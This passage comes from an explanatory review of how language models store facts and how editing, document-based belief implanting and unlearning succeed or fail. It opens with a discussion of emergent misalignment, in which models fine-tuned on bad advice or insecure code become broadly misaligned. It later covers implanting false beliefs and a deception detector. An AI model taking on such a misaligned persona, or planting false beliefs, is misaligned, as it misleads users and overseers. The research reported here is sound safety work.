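The hidden-variable explanation fits the evidence best, including Nadaf's finding that a fixed amount of bad advice caused more misalignment when it was spread over four subjects. Bad advice on many subjects suggests carelessness or malice, whereas bad medical advice alone could come from ignorance of medicine. The clearest counterexample is Han and McClelland's chess ranking, in which a single hidden order accounted for every training statement. That ranking was new to the models, whereas they already knew about Paris and the stock villain.

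Changes of persona seem easy to learn and to unlearn. About 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment from a model that Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had trained on insecure code. A single change in the model can alter the tone of every answer, whereas the names of 30 invented celebrities have to be learned separately. But the proposal can't be the whole explanation, because a hidden city or function is information, not a manner of speaking. It also doesn't explain why some habits stay tied to one system prompt.

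The evidence on prior likelihood is mixed. The Ankara result supports it. So does *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), which used a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. But Nadaf's Qwen model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts before training, and "x + 883" can hardly have been a likely answer before training either. It would be more accurate to say that the model must already be able to represent the answer.

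The best explanation probably combines parts of all three. One change to the model must fit many training examples, it must draw on something the model already represents, and the test question must contain whatever cue the change is attached to. A persona attached to the model's default state needs no special cue, which would explain why it can appear in any context. A reversed fact about an invented celebrity meets none of these conditions. But this explanation was devised after the results were known, and it doesn't predict which of several familiar concepts a model will generalise to. In Terry's work on sports fans, the politics of a region was an obvious candidate, but the training didn't generalise to it.

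## What follows for people who rely on, edit or delete stored knowledge?

A model's answer to one question is weak evidence about how it will answer other questions on the same fact. Edits often change the answer to the edited question but not the answers that should follow from it. Deleted facts can return in another language or through inference, although the problem looks smaller when researchers compare the model with one that was never trained on them.

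### One question or four?

As an invented example, suppose a model is tested on 100 facts with four questions about each, such as a direct and a reverse question, each in two wordings, and that it answers each of the four questions correctly for 80 of the facts. The number of facts it gets right on all four questions depends on how often its errors fall on the same facts.

If the model fails on the same 20 facts every time, it gets the other 80 right on all four questions. If it never fails on the same fact twice, its 4 × 20 = 80 errors fall on 80 different facts, which leaves only 20. If the errors are independent, the share is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. In general, for k questions that a model answers with accuracy p,

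max(0, 1 − k(1 − p)) ≤ share of facts right on all k questions ≤ p

| Where the errors fall | Facts right on all four | Facts wrong on all four | Of the 20 facts missed on one question, right on at least one other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the same 20 facts | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Independently | 41 | 0.2 | 19.8 |
| Never twice on the same fact | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A benchmark with one question per fact would give a score of 80% in all three cases. That is enough to compare models on that kind of question, and it shows that the model gets at most 80% of the facts right on all four questions. But it doesn't show whether that share is 80% or 20%. Separate averages for the four questions don't help, because each average is 80% in all three cases. Testers have to keep the four results for each fact together, as Calderon and colleagues did when they found that GPT-5 passed all four questions for far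 fewer facts than it passed the direct ones.

The last column shows why a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the fact. Unless the errors always fall on the same facts, a model that gets one question wrong can usually answer another about the same fact. A user can therefore rephrase the question or ask it in reverse. But if the replies conflict, a user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which is right, and even replies that agree can be wrong.

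### Changing one fact

People who edit a model want to change one answer and have the related answers follow. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether this happens. One of their edits gave the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. They then checked six kinds of related question:

| Question after the edit | What should happen |
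|---|---|
| Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | The answer is now Prince |
| What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | The answer now includes Carminowe's |
| Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | The answer now includes Carminowe |
| Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | The answer now includes Carminowe |
| Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson is still a right answer |
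| Who is Prince's mother? | The answer stays the same |

They applied three editing methods (MEND, ROME and MEMIT) to models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. They counted only edits that worked on the edited question itself, and only related questions about facts the model knew before the edit. Average accuracy over the six tests ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model, the method and the type of fact.

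Even those averages overstate how well the edits worked, because they include the test with the subject's other name, which the models almost always passed. In GPT-2, no method averaged 40% on implied facts such as Carminowe's sibling, on either kind of two-hop question, or on facts that should have stayed the same. So the edits damaged more than half of the unrelated facts tested about the same person. The question about Carminowe's sibling is also a reverse question, so failure there is expected from the reversal curse.

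The best results came from leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that" followed by the new fact. On average, this beat ROME by more than 10 points in one model and by 29 in another.

These are old models, and in a more recent paper, *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that the way researchers tested them made editing look worse than it is. They first give a reason to expect editing to fail. An edit specifies the answer to one question, but infinitely many models give that answer while differing on every other question, and nothing in the edit favours the consistent ones. Which model results depends on the editing method and the original model's weights.

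MEMIT, for example, makes its change where the model processes the subject's name. The edit could teach the model to answer one particular question about Prince with "Carminowe", or to answer any question about Prince that way. In three models, the edited answer also came up in 70% to 75% of questions about a different property of the same subject, compared with 18% to 21% of questions about the same property of a different subject. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) points to a similar weakness. It asked edited models to judge whether the new fact was true or false, so that they couldn't succeed by producing the new name, and concluded that editing takes too little account of meaning.

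However, when Ye and colleagues applied the same classic methods to recent chat models and asked questions as an ordinary user would, the models often gave answers that followed from the edit. Most earlier tests had asked the model to complete a bare sentence, such as "The name of the position held by the father of Thomas Davis Lamb is". In a chat, a model can first write out the edited fact and then reason from it, and this worked better with stronger models.

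This helps people who use edited models in chat, because the model can connect the edited fact to related facts as it writes. The edit may not have changed the rest of the stored knowledge, so the model is likely to miss those connections again if it has to answer at once.

Further training after an edit can also help. *EtCon* (2025) adds a stage that brings the model's written answers into line with the new fact. Accuracy was 24.2% on questions that joined two facts and 33.3% on questions that joined four, compared with 2.7% and 4.2% for an editing method without this stage. At least two thirds of the answers were still wrong, and the extra stage couldn't repair a model that the edit had ruined.

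### Facts implanted through documents

A more expensive approach is to train the model on thousands of documents written as though the new fact were true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) did this with 24 false statements, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each statement, another model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, at a cost of about $80. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

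One false fact was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Three tests checked whether its consequences followed:

- **Practical tasks.** The model had to write code for a smart oven or build a web page with a cake recipe.
- **Causal implications.** The model had to describe, for example, the safety rules about heat in a commercial bakery, without any mention of cakes at 450°F in the question.
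- **Rough estimates.** The model had to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and so on how hot they run.

Models trained on the documents usually gave answers that fitted the false fact, and so did models that had it in their prompt. AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights directly, did badly. When the researchers told the models that their training had included something false, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns, the prompted models often gave it up, but the models trained on documents mostly kept it unless it was blatantly false.

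The variety of the documents mattered a great deal, as it did for Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different instructions used to generate them. Paraphrases of a single description were enough for direct questions, and more variety added little. But more variety greatly improved results on tests of wider consequences.

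The result is weaker as evidence of inference, because the documents may have stated some of the consequences that the model later produced. The description the documents were based on included background, supporting arguments and possible implications. None of the three tests used a reverse question or another language.

Some of the implanted knowledge was also partial. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when the researchers asked the model to find errors in a text that contained it. Linear probes could still distinguish most implanted falsehoods from true statements, failing only on the most plausible ones, such as invented recent events.

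*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) objects that a model might be playing a role when it repeats an implanted fact, or might hold it only in some contexts. Checking for either is as hard as finding out what any other model believes. Slocum and colleagues partly answer this objection. They told an ordinary model to pretend that a false fact was true, and it gave the false answer to plain questions but kept up the pretence much less well when asked to scrutinise its reasoning. Models trained on documents kept to the false fact when asked to do the same, so they weren't pretending in that way. But the gravity example shows that the worry about context is justified.

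### Deleting a fact

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain texts had never been in its training data. Developers want this for private, copyrighted or dangerous material, because retraining a large model from scratch without it costs too much. In experiments with small sets of facts, researchers can retrain the model, and the retrained model shows how well a model can guess the answers without having seen those facts.

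Without this comparison it is easy to misread the results. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, taught Llama 3.1 8B facts about recent events in ten languages. They then applied six unlearning methods in one language at a time and asked about the facts in all ten. These are the percentages of answers that exactly matched the right one:

| Model | Language used for unlearning | Other nine languages |
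|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Never trained on the facts | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| After unlearning (range over six methods) | 0.6–3.1% | 1.2–6.5% |

Shao and colleagues call the forgetting incomplete because scores were higher in the other languages. Those average scores are not evidence that knowledge survived, though, because every method scored below the model that had never seen the facts. The evidence comes from particular pairs of languages. After one method removed the facts in Bengali, answers in English still overlapped with the right ones by 0.519 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the same method removed them in English, the overlap in Bengali was 0.009.

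The damage to neighbouring facts was clearer. Each deleted fact was paired with a neighbouring fact that the model was meant to keep, so a fact about Hurricane Helene might be paired with one about Hurricane Milton. One of the gentlest methods left the neighbouring facts intact in the language used for unlearning, but accuracy on them fell from 70% to 32% in the other languages. General tests can miss such damage. In a related experiment, a model's score on a reading test fell only from 80.9% to 78.7%, although the model answered just 3% of the neighbouring questions correctly in the language used for unlearning.

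Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, found more leakage in a much wider test, with 174 combinations of language and script. They measured the probability p that a model gives to the right answer and calculated the access that remains:

R = (p_unlearned − p_never trained) / (p_before − p_never trained)

An R of 0 means the model matches one that never saw the fact, and an R of 1 means unlearning had no effect. In the language used for unlearning, three methods brought R close to 0. When the question and answer were both in another language, the average R ranged from below 0 for one method to 0.37 for another. In the language where unlearning worked worst, 26% to 75% of the access to the fact remained.

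Changing the script of a question was sometimes enough to recover an answer that unlearning had suppressed. After unlearning with Hindi questions in Roman letters, the probability of the right answer to one such question fell from 0.538 to under 0.001, but for the same question in Hindi script it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. Wording also made a difference. After unlearning, the probability of the right answer to one English question was 0.83 with one wording and 0.62 with another.

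That last result seems to contradict Shao and colleagues, who found that rewording a question rarely brought a deleted fact back. Two differences between the tests probably explain this. Skow and colleagues stopped each method as soon as it had removed about 95% of the access in its own language, whereas the methods in the other study went further. Skow and colleagues also measured the probability of an answer they supplied, which can stay high even when the model wouldn't write that answer unprompted.

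*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports this unevenness between languages in three models, Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) found that forgetting carried over best between languages of the same family or script. Unlearning had mostly changed the later layers, which turn a concept into words, and had left the representations that languages share largely intact. By intervening while the models ran, without retraining them, the researchers restored about 50% of the deleted knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model, which suggests that unlearning had suppressed this knowledge without erasing it.

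### What the remaining facts imply

A model can also infer a deleted fact from others that remain. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) give an example from the Harry Potter books. If unlearning removes the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but leaves the fact that Arthur is the father of both, the model can infer the deleted fact. They found that models still made such inferences reliably when unlearning removed only the target fact.

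Their remedy is to remove enough supporting facts to break every chain that leads to the target. Each supporting fact has a cost equal to the model's confidence in it, and the method looks for the cheapest set. Suppose the model's confidence in the four parental links is as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Ron | Ginny |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur is the father of | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Molly is the mother of | 0.8 | 0.7 |

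To break both chains, the method has to remove one link from each row. The choice with the smallest total, 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, is to remove the two facts that name Ginny's parents, although the request didn't ask for the model to forget them. Deleting a fact thoroughly therefore means choosing which other true facts to lose, and the method can only break chains it has found. Removing every supporting fact would avoid the choice, but it does far more damage to the model.

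Other results suggest that unlearning can fail on questions that require inference, but that it is hard to predict when. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six unlearning methods on three models, using direct questions and six kinds of inference. They measured forgetting as the percentage of its original accuracy that a model lost. One method cut Qwen3-14B's accuracy on direct questions by 80.4%, but had no effect on questions that required reasoning back from a false consequence. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, another method cut accuracy on direct questions by only 22.0%, but by more than 80% on three kinds of inference. Forgetting was weaker on inference than on direct questions in 62 of the 108 comparisons, slightly more than half, so the direct questions were a poor guide to how much a model would forget on the others. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025)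 also concludes that tests which ignore related facts overestimate how well unlearning works.

However, some of what looks like recovered knowledge after unlearning may be ordinary guessing. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. After unlearning, these models answered altered versions of forgotten questions correctly about as often as a retrained model did.

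These findings limit what a developer can mean by saying that a model doesn't know something. One right answer that is too specific to be a guess disproves the claim, but wrong answers can't prove it, however many there are. If 300 varied questions fail to bring out a fact, a tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of questions from the same pool would succeed, but this result doesn't cover languages or chains of inference that were missing from the pool. A reliable claim would list the wordings, languages and inferences tested, and compare the results with those of a model that wasn't trained on the material. Keeping the material out of the training data supports a stronger claim, though a model may still infer some of it from the rest of the data.

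### Looking facts up

If stored knowledge is this hard to test, change and remove, one option is to keep the facts outside the weights. In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to consult a database while they write. When a model is about to state a fact, it writes a marker for the relation and the name of the subject, for example "population" and "Paris". The model's writing pauses while the program finds the value in the database and inserts it, and then the model continues.

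The training loss leaves out the inserted values:

L = −Σ m_t log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here m_t is 0 for tokens from the database and 1 for all others. Training therefore rewards the model for writing the correct database query, not for memorising the answer.

The table gives the percentage of right answers on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and things. For the middle column, the prompt included the database's facts about the subject.

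| Model size | Weights alone | Facts in the prompt | KARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.4% | 54.5% | 78.6% |
| 8 billion | 27.3% | 58.7% | 80.6% |

With the database, the smallest model did far better than a model 13 times its size did without it. KARLA's advantage over putting facts in the prompt didn't extend to longer texts. When the models wrote short biographies, KARLA was slightly less accurate than the prompt method at three of the four sizes tested.

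KARLA handles changed facts especially well. Crespin and colleagues took 400 entities and gave each one the facts of another of the same kind, so that Paris might get London's population and area. KARLA gave the new answers 96.1% of the time with no further training, compared with 87.3% for a model with the new facts in its prompt. The prompted model did worst on the most popular entities, at 77.8%, probably because the old facts about them are strongest in its weights. So stored knowledge can override the right answer even when it is in the prompt.

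KARLA has limits similar to several of the failures in stored knowledge. It looks up a value from its subject, so it can answer a reverse question only if the database also has an entry for the reverse direction. It can't yet chain several lookups to answer a two-hop question. It also has to identify which entity a name refers to, and the researchers had removed ambiguous names from PopQA.

Deleting an entry from the database doesn't delete the fact from the model either. If a lookup fails, the model falls back on its weights. With an empty database, the models still answered 18% to 27% of the PopQA questions correctly.

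### Thinking longer or storing more

Letting a model think before it answers helps it recall and combine stored facts, and doesn't require a database. But thinking can't supply a fact that was never stored, and it doesn't reliably correct a false one. Slocum and colleagues told a model with implanted falsehoods to look for contradictions and let it think for up to about 1,200 tokens, which made almost no difference to its answers. Thinking is a drawback for deletion, because it helps a model reconstruct removed facts.

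Training a model on more varied text makes facts easier to retrieve without reasoning or a search. But someone has to choose what the new texts cover and repeat the training when a fact changes.

| Problem | Look the fact up | Think longer | Train on more varied text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse question | Works if the search can start from either end | Works best with few candidates | Works for facts reversed in the new text |
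| Question in another language | Works if the search recognises the name | Helps a little | Works best with text in that language |
| Two facts to join | Needs a chain of lookups | Usually works if both facts are stored | Works for combinations in the new text |
| Fact never stored | Works | Doesn't work | Works |
| Fact has changed | Change the entry | Doesn't work | Train again |
| Fact must be deleted | Weights may still hold it | Makes inference easier | Leaves more versions to remove |

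The designs can be combined. A model that reasons and then looks up what it needs would avoid several of these problems, but it would still have to detect when a lookup is needed.

### A model that remembers less

Karpathy would go further and take most of the facts out of the weights. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview of October 2025, he said that pretraining fills a model with knowledge and, separately, makes it intelligent. He wants to keep the intelligent part, which he calls the "cognitive core". He guessed that such a core might need only about a billion parameters, and that in 20 years one could have a productive conversation with a model of that size. Asked about a fact it lacked, the model would detect that the fact was missing and look it up.

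He argues that memory hinders generalisation. People are bad at memorising, so they have to look for general patterns, whereas a language model can recite a random string after seeing it once or twice. He suspects that models rely on what they remember and therefore cope badly with anything unlike what is on the internet. When he wrote an unusual piece of software, coding models kept trying to replace his version of one component with the standard one.

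In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that carrying less information reduces computing costs, but he does not accept that knowledge tends to get in the way. If it does, he blames a lack of skill in using it. He also doubts that intelligence and knowledge can be separated so cleanly. He thinks a version of himself with the same reasoning ability but much less knowledge would be "effectively kind of dumb". He predicts that the idea of a cognitive core will prove wrong, and that a billion parameters won't be enough for good conversation.

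Neither offers an experiment, but the results for KARLA bear on both positions. The models ignored new facts most often for popular entities, about which they probably had the strongest memories. This supports Karpathy, as does the small difference between the smallest and largest models once both could use the database. But PopQA tests single facts and requires hardly any reasoning, so it can't show that a small core would reason well.

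Other results from the same system support Mowshowitz's position. Without a short description of each entity, KARLA's accuracy on PopQA fell by 13 to 23 points, because a model can't easily choose what to look up about an entity it can't identify. Crespin and colleagues conclude that looking facts up still draws on knowledge from pretraining. Karpathy partly agrees. He would keep a basic curriculum in the weights and remove only esoteric knowledge, because a model that had to look everything up couldn't reason on its own. He and Mowshowitz therefore disagree partly about how much knowledge to keep, and a small core would still need the facts used to decide what to look up.
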